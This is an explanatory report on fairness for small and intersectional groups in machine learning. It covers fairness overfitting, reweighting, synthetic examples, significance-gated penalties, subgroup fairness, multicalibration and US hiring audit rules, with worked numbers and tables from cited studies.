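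An auditor can combine the two approaches by dividing the 5% risk of a false alarm in advance. For example, five named groups could share 4%, which gives each a p-value limit of 0.008, and 100 groups found by a search could share the remaining 1%, which gives each a limit of 0.0001. The groups found by the search still need to be tested on fresh data. Few small groups will meet a limit that strict, so it makes sense to publish the near misses, with their sizes and p-values, as candidates for the next audit.

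## How can a model learn to serve groups with few examples?

Once an audit finds that a model serves a group badly, the developer has to improve the model for that group. The shortage of data that made the group hard to audit also makes it hard for the model to learn about the group.

### Why models fail small groups

Training usually minimises the average error over everyone in the data, so a group counts in proportion to its size. Suppose the data contain 9,900 people from a majority and 100 from a minority, and a change to the model would correct 20 mistakes about the minority but cause 30 about the majority. The minority's error rate would fall by 20 percentage points and the majority's would rise by only about 0.3. Minimising the average error would still rule out the change, because it adds 10 mistakes overall.

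Wang and colleagues distinguish this shortage from the usual one in machine learning, where a whole category, such as chairs, has too few examples. With small subgroups, the data include plenty of chairs but few wooden ones. A hospital may have data on thousands of sick patients but only a handful of sick Hispanic women over 80, so balancing the numbers of sick and healthy patients won't solve the problem.

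Developers often add a fairness penalty, so that training minimises

prediction error + λ × (average squared gap between each group and everyone else)

where λ sets how much fairness counts. But the gaps come from the training data. If a group has five positive cases and a real TPR of 0.85, its measured TPR is typically off by 16 points, and the penalty pushes the model to correct that error as if it were unfairness. The result is fairness overfitting, in which the gap shrinks in the training data but not for new people.

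*Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Laakom, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured the gap between men's and women's predictions on COMPAS. With ordinary training and with three kinds of fairness penalty, the gap was larger for new defendants than for those in the training data, especially when the training set was small. Some penalties doubled the difference between the two gaps. The paper also proves an upper limit on this difference. Other things being equal, the limit is proportional to 1/(n₁ + 2) + 1/(n₂ + 2), where n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. With 1,000 people, it is about five times as high for groups of 950 and 50 as for two groups of 500. For equalized odds, the limit depends on the size of the smallest combination of group and true outcome. *MIFair* (2026) reports a similar limitation of its own fairness penalty, which has less data under equal opportunity because only positive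 cases count.

*FRAPPE* (2023) gives an extreme example from the Adult dataset. When only 0.1% of the training data had group labels (fewer than 50 people), a penalty almost eliminated the gap in false positive rates among those people, while the gap in the test data kept growing. *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (2021) describes a further problem with large neural networks, which can memorise the training data and classify everyone in every subgroup correctly, leaving no visible disparity to penalise. Calculating the penalty on separate data may not help, because the network can overfit that data too.

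### Reweighting and resampling

The simplest remedy is to make each member of a small group count for more. In the example of 9,900 and 100 people, giving every minority member a weight of 99 gives the two groups equal total weight. Resampling has much the same effect by copying minority members or leaving out majority members.

Neither method adds information about the minority. One wrong label among the 100 minority members now does as much damage as 99 wrong labels in the majority. Leaving out majority members until the groups are the same size would discard 9,800 of the 10,000 people. Other methods adjust the weights during training, but Wang and colleagues object that this lets an algorithm decide which individuals to overvalue or undervalue.

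Neural networks learn from small batches of data, and Laakom and colleagues tried making each batch half men and half women. The table shows the gap in percentage points between the sexes on new COMPAS defendants.

| Fairness penalty | People in training set | Ordinary batches | Balanced batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffDP | 250 | 5.6 | 4.2 |
| DiffDP | 2,500 | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| HSIC | 250 | 10.1 | 5.9 |
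| HSIC | 2,500 | 9.8 | 0.8 |
| Prejudice Remover | 250 | 12.8 | 10.6 |
| Prejudice Remover | 2,500 | 13.6 | 12.6 |

Under two of the penalties, balancing removed about 90% of the gap with 2,500 people but only 25% and 42% with 250, so it helped least where data were scarcest. The experiment also had only two groups. With 80 subgroups, a balanced batch of 256 would hold about three people from each, and the same few members of the smallest subgroups would keep reappearing.

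### Artificial examples and generated faces

A developer can also add artificial people to the training data. SMOTE, a standard method, picks two similar members of the small group and creates a new one between them. From a 62-year-old with 12 years of schooling and a 68-year-old with 16, it might create a 65-year-old with 14. This gives the model more variety than copies do, but it can't supply kinds of people that the sample missed.

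Wang and colleagues see no obvious moral problem with mixing rows of numbers in this way, but generating images of faces can raise one. Researchers have used image generators to produce extra faces for training, and Wang and colleagues write that some of the results can feel like blackface, the racist practice in which white performers used makeup to caricature Black people. Given that history, the images may be harmful even if they make the software more accurate.

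However, the generated faces might help software work for people it now fails, and the alternative is to collect more photographs of minority people, which reduces their privacy and may exploit them. If the harm comes from people seeing the images, generating them may be acceptable as long as only a model processes them. Wang and colleagues leave these questions open.

The last argument is hard to apply, because someone has to look at the faces to check their quality. The images may also add little, because a generator reproduces the range of faces it learned from, and Khan and Fu argued that face datasets contain a narrow range of Black faces. Paying consenting participants, as Sony did for its benchmark, avoids both problems but costs much more.

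### Borrowing from parent groups

Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Data Generation for Intersectional Fairness by Leveraging Hierarchical Group Structure*, generate only the lists of numbers that encode a text or an image, so their method never produces a picture. It borrows from a subgroup's parent groups, which are the groups left after dropping one axis. African American men under 45 have three parents: African American men, men under 45, and African Americans under 45. In a dataset of tweets, this subgroup had 3,277 examples, compared with 14,171 for all men. The method has four steps:

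1. Draw one example from each parent group, all with the same true label.
2. Add them together, with weights, to make one artificial example.
3. Adjust the weights until the artificial examples collectively resemble both the real subgroup and its parents.
4. Train the classifier on real and artificial examples, with equal numbers from every subgroup.

All subgroups share one set of weights for each label, because a small subgroup has too few examples to learn its own. These are the results for the tweets, where the task was to detect hate speech, and for written answers that indicate anxiety:

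| Dataset | Training | Balanced accuracy | False positive rate, best-served group | False positive rate, worst-served group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | Ordinary | 81% | 18% | 46% |
| Tweets | With artificial examples | 81% | 6% | 36% |
| Anxiety | Ordinary | 63% | 25% | 51% |
| Anxiety | With artificial examples | 60% | 13% | 35% |

The researchers conclude that the method avoids levelling down, which is true of false positives. But balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive rate and the share of negative cases that the model clears, so if it stays at 81% while the overall false positive rate falls, the true positive rate must fall by the same amount. Part of the improvement may therefore come from flagging fewer people in every group, which a developer could achieve by raising the threshold.

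The choice of parent groups also mattered less than expected. As a control, the researchers generated examples from unrelated groups. For instance, the examples for European American men under 45 came from the parent groups of African American women over 45. On the tweets, the unfairness score was 0.46 with ordinary training, 0.29 with the unrelated groups and 0.27 with the real parent groups. This is the α-intersectional score, whose printed formula can penalise equality, so the comparison is weaker than a comparison of error rates would be. On photographs of faces, the real parent groups did better only as the number of axes grew.

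### Do groups share predictive patterns?

Borrowing from other groups works best if the same patterns hold in them. Wang and colleagues tested this in 2022 with census data from California. They trained a small neural network on each group separately, using the same number of people each time, and tested it on Black women. They measured AUROC because it ignores differences in base rates, which a developer can correct more easily by adjusting thresholds. The table gives AUROC multiplied by 100, with 95% margins of error of 1 or 2.

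| Prediction | Trained on Black women | White women | Black men | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 75 | 77 | 75 | 76 |
| Public health insurance | 74 | 71 | 73 | 72 |
| Commute over 20 minutes | 67 | 63 | 64 | 59 |

For income, the choice of training group made little difference. For commuting, a model trained on Black women did clearly better than one trained on white men. The insurance results suggest a similar pattern, but the margins of error for Black women and Black men overlap.

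In a follow-up experiment, the researchers tested whether a model could learn the patterns it needed to make predictions for Black women from data on Black men and white women. They found the mix of these two groups that performed best on a validation set of Black women, then replaced some of the people in that mix with Black women, keeping the total constant. For insurance, this hardly improved the AUROC, so the model could learn most of the relevant patterns from people who shared one trait with Black women. For commuting, the AUROC rose, which suggests a pattern specific to Black women, although the results were noisy.

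The data a developer needs to collect depends on the outcome. For a task like the income task, the developer can train on whoever is available. For one like the insurance task, extra data on Black men and white women can make up for a shortage of data on Black women. For one like the commuting task, the developer has to recruit more Black women. In all three cases, the developer needs data on Black women for evaluation, to tell which case applies.

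That requirement limits the test's usefulness, because a group has to be large enough to train a model before anyone can learn whether it needs more data. The results also come from one state and one kind of model. Wang and colleagues warn that groups with a shared trait don't always share patterns. For some predictions, gay men and gay women may have little in common. They also warn that relying too much on borrowed data could erase the distinctive effects that intersectionality is about.

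### Optimising for the worst-off group

Another approach is to change the goal of training from the lowest average error to the lowest error for the worst-served group. One way is to train a model, find the group with the highest error, give it more weight and repeat. Suppose 90% of people belong to a majority and 10% to a minority, and a developer can choose between two models:

| | Majority error | Minority error | Average error |
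|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5% | 30% | 7.5% |
| Model B | 10% | 18% | 10.8% |

Ordinary training leads to model A and worst-group training to model B. Making a model worse for the majority alone does not improve the worst-group objective, though it can reduce a penalty on gaps. But worst-group training can slightly reduce accuracy for many people, and it can concentrate on a group whose outcomes are hard to predict. With many small groups, the highest measured error may also be due to chance. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* calls these methods "certainty-blind" for this reason.

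Comparing every pair of groups during training is also slow. Rus, Yates and de Rijke tested shortcuts for systems that rank people in *Judiciously Reducing Sub-group Comparisons for Learning Intersectional Fair Representations*. One shortcut is to compare only two groups that differ on every axis, such as women from outside the EU and men from inside it. If the worst-off group is too small to learn from, training can use a larger pair of opposite groups instead.

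On medical data with three identity axes, the most disadvantaged group originally had 1 of the top 100 places. One of the researchers' methods raised this to 4 when it compared all pairs, 6 when it compared the two extremes and 9 when it used the stand-ins. But on COMPAS, the stand-ins lowered the most disadvantaged group's share of the top 500 from 10% to 9%. The researchers think stand-ins can fail when disadvantages don't add up evenly across axes. A second method gave the group at most 3 places on the medical data, whichever groups it compared.

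### Choosing which groups to correct

Three recent methods limit which groups affect training, to avoid fitting noise. They select these groups differently, but all give the smallest groups the least protection.

*Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) lists every subgroup above a minimum size, plus groups defined by one or two traits. The researchers use adversarial training, in which a second network, the discriminator, learns to infer people's groups from the model's predictions while the model learns to make this harder. Training a separate discriminator for every group would be slow, so they use one that learns how to weight all the listed groups while it learns to use the predictions. They prove that if the strongest link it can find between the predictions and the weighted groups is weak, the gap is small for every group on the list.

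They also show that the error in measuring the largest gap grows roughly with √(log(number of groups)/size of the smallest group). Going from 100 groups to 10,000 increases the error by about 40%, while reducing the smallest group's size from 400 to 4 multiplies it by ten. Evaluating many groups therefore adds little error, provided that the groups are large.

The method performed about as well as simpler ones on two datasets with few sparse groups. It did best on a dataset of 1,994 US communities with 18 yes-or-no attributes, which define 262,144 possible subgroups. Only 1,180 of these appear in the data, and all but five contain at most 1% of the communities. The minimum size was 1%, so the method constrained about five full subgroups and relied on broader groups for the rest. The test also multiplied each subgroup's gap by its share of the data, so tiny subgroups hardly affected the score.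 Kim and colleagues say their method can't guarantee fairness for small groups. It can, however, use people with missing labels by counting them only in the groups their known traits define.

Němeček and colleagues instead set a hard limit on unfairness. They use mixed-integer optimisation, which can prove that a solution is the best possible, given enough time. The solver finds an accurate model, searches for the subgroup that the model treats most unfairly, and adds a constraint for that subgroup if the unfairness exceeds the limit. It repeats this until it finds no more violations. On one census dataset with 56 million possible subgroups, the solver needed only about ten constraints on average.

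The models kept almost exactly to the limit on the training data and mostly stayed within 1.5 times the limit on new data, with a modest loss of accuracy. The solver had up to four hours per model, and the researchers tested only linear models trained on 10,000 people. The limit itself is also weaker than it sounds:

(share of the data that are the group's true negatives) × (gap in false positive rate) ≤ 0.01

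A group with fewer than 100 actual negatives among the 10,000 people can't exceed this limit, even if the model wrongly flags all of them. Nearly all of the 56 million subgroups must be that small.

### SAFER: correcting only what the evidence supports

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* introduces SAFER (Significance-Aware Fairness Regularizer), which penalises a disparity only if the data support it. For each group, it calculates how poorly the group's results fit the rate for everyone else. Suppose the model catches 14 of a group's 25 positive cases, or 56%, while the TPR for a very large comparison population is 85%. The evidence statistic is

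Λ = 2 × [14 log(0.56/0.85) + 11 log(0.44/0.15)] = 12.0

The square root, 3.5, is roughly the number of standard errors between the two rates. The gate opens at 1.96, which here means a gap of about 16 points. The actual gap is 29 points, so SAFER penalises the 13 points above that threshold. If the model had caught 20 of the 25 cases, the gap would be 5 points and the square root only 0.7, so the gate would stay closed.

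The gate changes the penalty gradually, and the calculation uses smoothed versions of the model's yes-or-no decisions, because training relies on measuring the effect of small changes. The threshold stays fixed within each training step so that training can't lower the penalty just by making the estimate of the gap less certain. A small extra penalty applies to every group regardless of the gate, because corrections otherwise stall as gaps approach the threshold.

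The researchers compared SAFER with an ordinary fairness penalty on five datasets. For each method, the table gives the lowest log loss among settings that at least halved the average significant excess. Significant excess counts only the part of a gap that chance can't easily explain. Log loss measures the error in predicted probabilities, so lower is better, and always predicting 50% scores 0.693.

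| Dataset | Positive cases per group in training | SAFER | Ordinary penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 4.9 | 0.383 | 0.411 |
| German credit | 10.9 | 0.535 | 0.536 |
| Taiwan credit | 11.6 | 0.448 | 0.453 |
| COMPAS | 35.5 | 0.625 | 0.634 |
| Public health insurance | 103.5 | 0.520 | 0.522 |

The advantage is clearest on Adult, which has the least data per group, and small elsewhere. The comparison also somewhat favours SAFER, because SAFER is designed to reduce the score that sets the fairness requirement. Removing the gate gives stronger evidence that the gate is useful. On the German credit data, where the audit found almost no significant disparities, SAFER's log loss stayed near 0.53 as the researchers increased the fairness weight to 20. Without the gate, log loss rose to about 0.69, so correcting what was probably noise had made the model nearly useless.

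The researchers also trained models on their artificial data, in which 24 small groups had a TPR 15 points below the reference group's. For the twelve smallest groups, which had about six positive cases each, an ordinary penalty reduced the average measured gap by 9.0 points in the training data but only 3.7 in the test data. At a similar log loss, SAFER reduced it by 9.8 points in the training data and 7.1 in the test data. SAFER's improvement is surprising because the gate should have been closed for most of those groups. It probably occurred because all 24 groups had the same kind of shortfall, so changes that helped the larger ones also helped the smaller ones.

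A tiny group with a problem of its own would not benefit in this way. A 15-point shortfall is rarely statistically significant in a group with 5 positive cases, so SAFER would usually treat it as noise and leave it almost uncorrected. The method thus applies the optimist's presumption of fairness during training.

The researchers acknowledge this risk and suggest collecting more data, pooling related groups, or adopting rules that don't depend on statistical significance alone. A developer can also require less evidence. Accepting a 20% risk of a false alarm instead of 5% would open the gate at 1.28 standard errors instead of 1.96. This would protect more small groups but make the model fit more noise.

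## Can a model be made fair to every definable group at once?

Listing every group becomes impractical as the number of identity axes grows. Developers can instead choose a class of rules that determine group membership from a person's recorded traits, and require the model to be fair to every group defined by a rule in that class. The class might contain every combination of traits, such as "Black and female and over 60", or every small decision tree.

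Two teams proposed this independently. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) applied it to selection rates and error rates in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, and Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) applied it to calibration in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. Neither team required fairness for every possible set of people. One such set contains exactly the people a model gets wrong, so only a perfect model could be fair to it.

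### Subgroup fairness

Kearns and colleagues call a model fair if every group in the class satisfies

(group's share of the population) × (gap between the group's selection rate and the overall rate) ≤ γ

where γ is a small tolerance. For false positive rates, the share counts only the group's true negatives. Some tolerance is needed because exact equality across so many groups is rarely achievable. Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, likewise propose a small allowance for differences in false negative rates.

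With a γ of 0.01, a group that makes up half the population can have a gap of up to 2 percentage points, and one that makes up a tenth can have a gap of up to 10. The employer who hired only Black men and white women far exceeds this limit, because each subgroup is a quarter of the applicants and has a hiring rate 50 points from the average, which gives 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125.

The amount of data needed depends on how flexible the rules are, not directly on how many groups they describe. The usual measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, which is the largest number of people that the rules can divide in every possible way. Rules of the form "older than x" have a VC dimension of 1. They can include or exclude any one person, but they can't include a 30-year-old while excluding a 50-year-old. To estimate all the weighted gaps to within ε, for any model the training might produce, a developer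 needs a sample of roughly

(VC dimension of the models + VC dimension of the group rules)/ε²

ignoring constants and logarithms. For combinations of yes-or-no traits, going from 10 traits to 20 raises the number of full combinations from 1,024 to over a million but only about doubles the data needed to audit a given model.

### Why auditing is hard

Checking each group takes too long when there are millions, so the auditor needs a way to search for the worst-treated group. Kearns and colleagues proved that this search is equivalent to a known problem in machine learning.

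Suppose a model selects 50% of all applicants but 80% of those in a group that makes up 20% of the pool. It must then select 42.5% of everyone else. An auditor who guesses "selected" for the group's members and "rejected" for all others will be right 62% of the time, 12 points better than a coin flip. That advantage is twice the group's weighted gap, which is its share of applicants times the difference between its selection rate and the overall rate (0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06). Conversely, if a rule based on protected traits predicts the model's decisions better than chance, the people it picks out, or the people it leaves out, are a group whose selection rate differs from the overall rate.

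Weak agnostic learning means finding a rule that beats chance when there may be no rule that fits perfectly. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no algorithm can always do this in a reasonable time, even for simple classes such as combinations of yes-or-no traits. These results concern the worst case, however, and methods such as logistic regression often find good rules in real data. An auditor can use these methods to look for unfairness and directly measure the gap for any badly treated group they find, but such a group may still exist even if they find none.

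### A game between a learner and an auditor

To train a fair model, Kearns and colleagues set up a game between two algorithms, a learner and an auditor:

1. The learner trains a model to make as few errors as possible.
2. The auditor searches for the group with the largest weighted gap, averaged over all the models so far.
3. If that gap exceeds γ, the learner trains another model, with penalties for unfairness to the groups found so far.
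4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results settle down. The final system picks one of the models at random for each decision.

Because of the last step, two people with identical data can get different decisions. The system can also satisfy the fairness requirement by levelling down, since a model that rejects everyone has no gaps between groups.

The researchers proved that one version of the game reaches a nearly optimal solution in a limited number of rounds, provided that both players can solve their learning problems perfectly. But for 1,994 records, a precision of 0.01 and 95% confidence, the published settings require about 66 billion rounds. The researchers therefore used a simpler version in their experiments, which is guaranteed to converge eventually but not within a set number of rounds.

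### The first experiments

The first test predicted which of 1,994 US communities were in the top 30% for violent crime, using data that Kim and colleagues also used in 2025. Each group rule applied a cut-off to a weighted sum of 18 features, mostly about race. The researchers obtained models ranging from one with a 12% error rate and an unfairness of 0.025 to one with a 21% error rate and no measured unfairness. Predicting low crime everywhere would give a 30% error rate.

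A follow-up study, *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018), added datasets on law students, school pupils and incomes. It compared the game with an algorithm that equalises false positive rates only for marginal groups. On three of the four datasets, the marginal algorithm left much more subgroup unfairness at similar error rates. On the law school data, marginal fairness also produced subgroup fairness. Fairness gerrymandering can therefore arise unintentionally, but it doesn't always.

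The loss of accuracy also varied by dataset. On the communities data, cutting unfairness from 0.026 to under 0.005 raised the error rate from 12% to 16%. For a group whose low-crime communities make up a tenth of the data, that means reducing a gap of 26 points to less than 5. On the pupils' data, eliminating measured unfairness raised the error rate by only 2 points. On the income data, the game still hadn't converged after about 180,000 rounds, although it had produced some useful models by then.

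The auditor in these experiments was a quick approximation, so it could have missed unfair groups. To check, the researchers tested 400 groups exhaustively, using only the white and Black shares of each community's population. At the start, 61% of the groups had unfairness above 0.02, and the model wrongly labelled mostly white communities as high-crime more often than mostly Black ones. The bias had reversed by round 7 and reversed again by round 13. After 1,301 rounds, no group's unfairness exceeded 0.0028.

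This shows that the search worked with two protected features, but it may not work with 18. A larger weakness is that the researchers measured fairness on their training data. The communities model used 122 features, so the formula above would require over a million records to guarantee a precision of 0.01, but the dataset had fewer than 2,000. The researchers expected real results to be much better than this worst-case guarantee, but models often overfit fairness constraints.

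### Do small groups count for less?

Himmelreich and colleagues object to multiplying each gap by the group's share of the population. Suppose a model is right about 85% of people overall but only 15% of one group, a gap of 0.7. If the group is 1% of the population, the weighted gap is 0.007. If the group is 20%, it is 0.14 (the paper prints 0.014, an arithmetic slip). With a tolerance of 0.01, the model passes in the first case and fails in the second. A model could be wrong about every member of a group smaller than 1% and still pass.

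Himmelreich and colleagues argue that this lowers the standard for the people whom fairness measures should protect, since disadvantaged groups are often underrepresented in data. It may also discourage data collection. If a developer gathers more data on a group, raising its share of the dataset from 1% to 20%, the same model can go from passing to failing. They report seeing this disincentive in their own experiments. An auditor could avoid it by using the group's share of the real population instead of its share of the dataset, but small groups would still have little protection.

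Kearns and colleagues defend weighting gaps by group size on the grounds that nobody can measure a tiny group's gap precisely, so a requirement that ignored size would be impossible to verify. But this justifies less leniency towards small groups than the formula gives. In a sample of 10,000 people, a rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 points for a group of 100 and 1.1 points for a group of 2,000. Multiplying these by each group's share of the sample gives 0.05 and 0.22 points, so the formula more than cancels the small group's extra noise. Multiplying by the square root of the share would cancel it exactly. In the example, if the 1% group had 100 people, its accuracy of 15% would be nearly 20 standard errors below the overall rate, and the model would still pass.

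Researchers still weight gaps by group size. Němeček and colleagues set the same kind of limit in 2026, and Kim and colleagues used this weighting in their tests.

### Multicalibration

Multicalibration extends calibration to many groups at once. It requires predicted probabilities to match observed frequencies within every group of a large, overlapping family.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues were concerned about models whose forecasts are accurate for a group on average but ignore differences within it. A lender could give everyone in a poor community the same low score, equal to the community's average repayment rate. The scores would be calibrated for the community, but the lender would refuse loans to its creditworthy members. If a rule in the class can identify those members, multicalibration requires the lender to score them correctly.

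They also argue that equal error rates, which Kearns and colleagues' method can enforce, are sometimes the wrong goal. Tay-Sachs disease is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population, so accurate predictions may produce more false positives among them. Lowering their predicted risk to equalise the error rates would make the predictions less accurate. But multicalibration treats the recorded outcomes as the truth. If past discrimination made a group less able to repay loans, a multicalibrated model will reproduce that effect. And if the data contain nothing that distinguishes a community's creditworthy members, no rule can identify them.

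The algorithm starts with any set of predictions and corrects them:

1. Divide the predictions into ranges, such as 0–10% and 10–20%.
2. Look for a group and a range in which the average prediction differs from the actual frequency by more than the tolerance.
3. Shift the predictions for those people by the difference.
4. Repeat until there are no such groups and ranges left.

In the earlier lending example, the model predicts a 50% chance of repayment for everyone in four equal-sized subgroups, but 80% of Black women and white men repay and only 20% of Black men and white women do. The last column gives the average squared error, counting repayment as 1 and default as 0.

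| Correction | New prediction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 50% for everyone | 0.2500 |
| Black women with a score of 50% | 80% | 0.2275 |
| Black people with a score of 50% (now only men) | 20% | 0.2050 |
| Women with a score of 50% (now only white women) | 20% | 0.1825 |
| Everyone left with a score of 50% (white men) | 80% | 0.1600 |

At the start, the model is calibrated for Black borrowers as a whole. After the first correction, the only Black borrowers who still have a score of 50% are men, which exposes an error that the average had hidden. If the class contained only marginal groups, the algorithm would have made no corrections.

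### Why the corrections stop

Since groups overlap, fixing the predictions for one can spoil them for another, and it isn't obvious that the process ever ends. The proof that it does relies on the squared error. If predictions for some set of people are too low by d on average, raising them all by d reduces the average squared error within the set by

2d × d − d² = d²

The reduction for the whole population is d² multiplied by the set's share. Correcting a gap of 0.1 for 5% of people therefore lowers the squared error by 0.05 × 0.1² = 0.0005. If everyone starts with a prediction of 50%, the squared error starts at 0.25 and can't fall below zero, so there can be at most 500 corrections of that size or larger. A later correction may partly undo an earlier one, but each still reduces the total squared error.

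The same argument explains why multicalibration does not have to make a model less accurate. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) notes that the corrections can only lower the squared error, though they make the model more complex. According to *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024), the developer saves the corrections as a list and applies them in order to each new person's prediction.

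This reasoning assumes that the algorithm knows the true frequencies. With a limited sample, it may adjust its predictions to fit chance patterns, and the risk grows because each correction determines which sets it checks next. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit this overfitting with a technique from privacy research. The algorithm submits its current average for a set. If that average is close enough, the algorithm learns only that. Otherwise, it receives an estimate of the correct value with noise added.

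The multicalibration guarantee covers only groups above a minimum size, but unlike subgroup fairness, it applies the same tolerance to all of them. This requires more data. Under the paper's bound, halving the minimum group size multiplies the required sample by about 2.8, and halving the tolerance multiplies it by about 45. Squaring the number of groups only about doubles it. Learning a multicalibrated model is also computationally as hard as weak agnostic learning, so a large class of groups can still be too slow to search.

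### Doing as well as possible for each group

A related goal, multi-group learning, is to train one model that predicts about as well for each group as the best available model would for that group alone. This does not require equal accuracy across groups, since the model can make more errors for a group whose outcomes are harder to predict, as long as no available alternative would do much better for that group.

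Whenever an alternative model makes fewer errors on some group, the developer can use it for that group's members. This process must also end, for a similar reason. If the group is 5% of the population and the alternative's error rate is 2 points lower, the overall error rate falls by 0.1 points. Because the overall rate can't fall below zero, the developer can make at most 1,000 switches that each lower it by 0.1 points or more. The comparisons must again use enough data to rule out chance, so the method can do little for a group with a handful of members.

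*Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (2022) gives an efficient way to turn multicalibrated predictions into decisions that satisfy various other fairness constraints when groups intersect. A lender could therefore make its forecasts accurate first and then decide whether to equalise error rates.

### Is the extra step worth it?

Ordinary training also minimises prediction error, so it may produce a multicalibrated model without corrections. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, tested this on five tabular, two text and two image datasets, each with 10 to 20 overlapping groups. They ran correction algorithms more than 40,000 times on the tabular data alone.

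The table shows the calibration error, in percentage points, for the worst-served group in MEPS, a US health survey with about 10,000 records. Lower is better. The game-based version is a newer family of algorithms that, in theory, needs less data. Isotonic regression is a standard method that adjusts all scores with a single curve, regardless of group.

| Model | No correction | Original algorithm | Game-based version | Isotonic regression |
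|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 8.6 | 10.4 | 7.6 | 8.9 |
| Random forest | 8.3 | 10.4 | 10.1 | 8.4 |
| Logistic regression | 8.3 | 10.4 | 9.0 | 9.7 |
| Support vector machine | 18.6 | 10.4 | 15.5 | 21.8 |
| Decision tree | 16.6 | 10.4 | 15.5 | 18.6 |
| Naive Bayes | 28.7 | 10.4 | 15.5 | 12.2 |

Neither multicalibration algorithm significantly improved the first three models, which were already fairly well calibrated, but both improved the other three. Data held back for corrections can't be used for training, and the original algorithm's best setting probably held back all of it, which would explain why its results are identical in every row. Its accuracy was 83.5%, compared with 86.4% for the uncorrected neural network. On a mortgage dataset, where the uncorrected models were less well calibrated, the corrections reduced the worst group's error by 3 to 7 points.

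The original algorithm was more useful for text and images, where it helped in five of six experiments. It cut the worst group's error from 7 points to 2 for a model that classified medical images, and from 9 to 5 for one that rated product reviews. For a model that detected toxic comments, it cut the error from 6 points to 4.3, but isotonic regression, a simpler method, cut it to 3.2. A developer should therefore try isotonic regression first.

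Hansen and colleagues chose groups that practitioners might want to protect, most of them defined by one or two traits. Their results don't show whether ordinary training is good enough for thousands of narrower groups, which are the main reason to use multicalibration.

### Naming features instead of groups

Most multicalibration software still requires a list of groups. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method used at Meta that needs only a list of features to protect, such as age and country. It trains a series of decision trees to correct a model's predictions, using the features and the predictions as inputs. A branch of a tree can then represent a set such as "adults in the US with a score between 20% and 30%", which is the kind of set that multicalibration checks. Each round of training starts from the previous round's corrected predictions, and training stops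 when another round would make predictions worse on separate data.

Meta has used the method on hundreds of models. In live tests, it significantly outperformed Platt scaling, a standard calibration method, on 24 of 27 models. Across more than 120 models on another platform, it improved log loss for 88.7% and calibration error for 86.0%. These figures measure overall predictions, so they don't show how much predictions improved for any intersectional subgroup.

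Tax and colleagues' measure of multicalibration partly answers the objection about group size. It divides each group's weighted gap by the variation expected from chance. If one group is a hundredth the size of another, its gap therefore has to be ten times as large to count as equally serious, rather than a hundred times.

The method's safeguards against overfitting still limit how much it can help the smallest groups. Each final branch of a tree must contain a minimum amount of information, measured as the sum of p(1 − p) over the people in it, where p is each person's predicted probability. Twenty people with predictions of 50% contribute 5, but twenty with predictions of 1% contribute about 0.2. If a model wrongly gives a tiny group very low predictions, the trees may be unable to single the group out for correction.

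## What do hiring audits require and find?

Developers can usually choose which groups to compare and which measures to use. In hiring, however, US federal guidelines and a New York City law prescribe a calculation based on the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Researchers have tried this calculation on millions of real applications.

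### The four-fifths rule

The federal guidelines, which date from 1978, generally treat an impact ratio below four-fifths (0.8) as evidence of "adverse impact" (Equal Employment Opportunity Commission [EEOC], 2024). If an employer selects 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.75. The guidelines treat a selection procedure with adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer can validate it, for example by showing that it predicts job performance. An employer can be liable even if nobody meant to discriminate, under a legal doctrine called disparate impact.

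The ratio doesn't account for how many people are in each group. Suppose an employer's real selection rate is 50% for every group. The observed rate for a group of 20 still has a 13% chance of falling below four-fifths of a very large group's rate by luck, compared with 2% for a group of 100. If the real rate is only 10%, the chance for the group of 100 rises to 21%.

The guidelines therefore make exceptions in both directions. A ratio below 0.8 may not count if the numbers are small and the gap isn't statistically significant. A ratio above 0.8 may count if the gap is significant in both statistical and practical terms. Bommasani and colleagues, who analysed hiring data from the vendor pymetrics, use a common significance test:

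z = (s₁ − s₂)/√(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here s₁ and s₂ are the selection rates of the most selected group and the group of interest, n₁ and n₂ are their sizes, and p is the selection rate for the two groups together. The gap is significant if z is at least 1.96. With 200 white and 40 Black applicants, selection rates of 60% and 45% give a z of 1.75, so the gap could be due to chance. With 80 Black applicants and the same rates, z is 2.28.

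When the numbers are too small, the guidelines let agencies consider results from a longer period or from similar uses of the selection procedure elsewhere. If an employer hasn't kept the required records and employs few members of a group compared with the labour market, agencies may infer adverse impact, so missing data can count against the employer, as in the pessimist's test.

The rule applies to "any race, sex, or ethnic group" and doesn't mention combinations. The employer in the first example, who hired only Black men and white women, would have a perfect ratio of 1 for both race and sex. Under the guidelines' "bottom line" approach, agencies usually won't examine the separate steps of a hiring process that has no adverse impact overall. Screening software that rejects many Black applicants may therefore escape scrutiny if later interviews offset the effect.

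### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City does require employers to check combinations. Local Law 144 of 2021 bars them from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out what the auditor must calculate:

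1. The selection rate and impact ratio for each sex.
2. The same for each of seven racial and ethnic categories.
3. The same for each combination of the two, which makes 14 subgroups.
4. The number of people the tool assessed whose sex or race is unknown.

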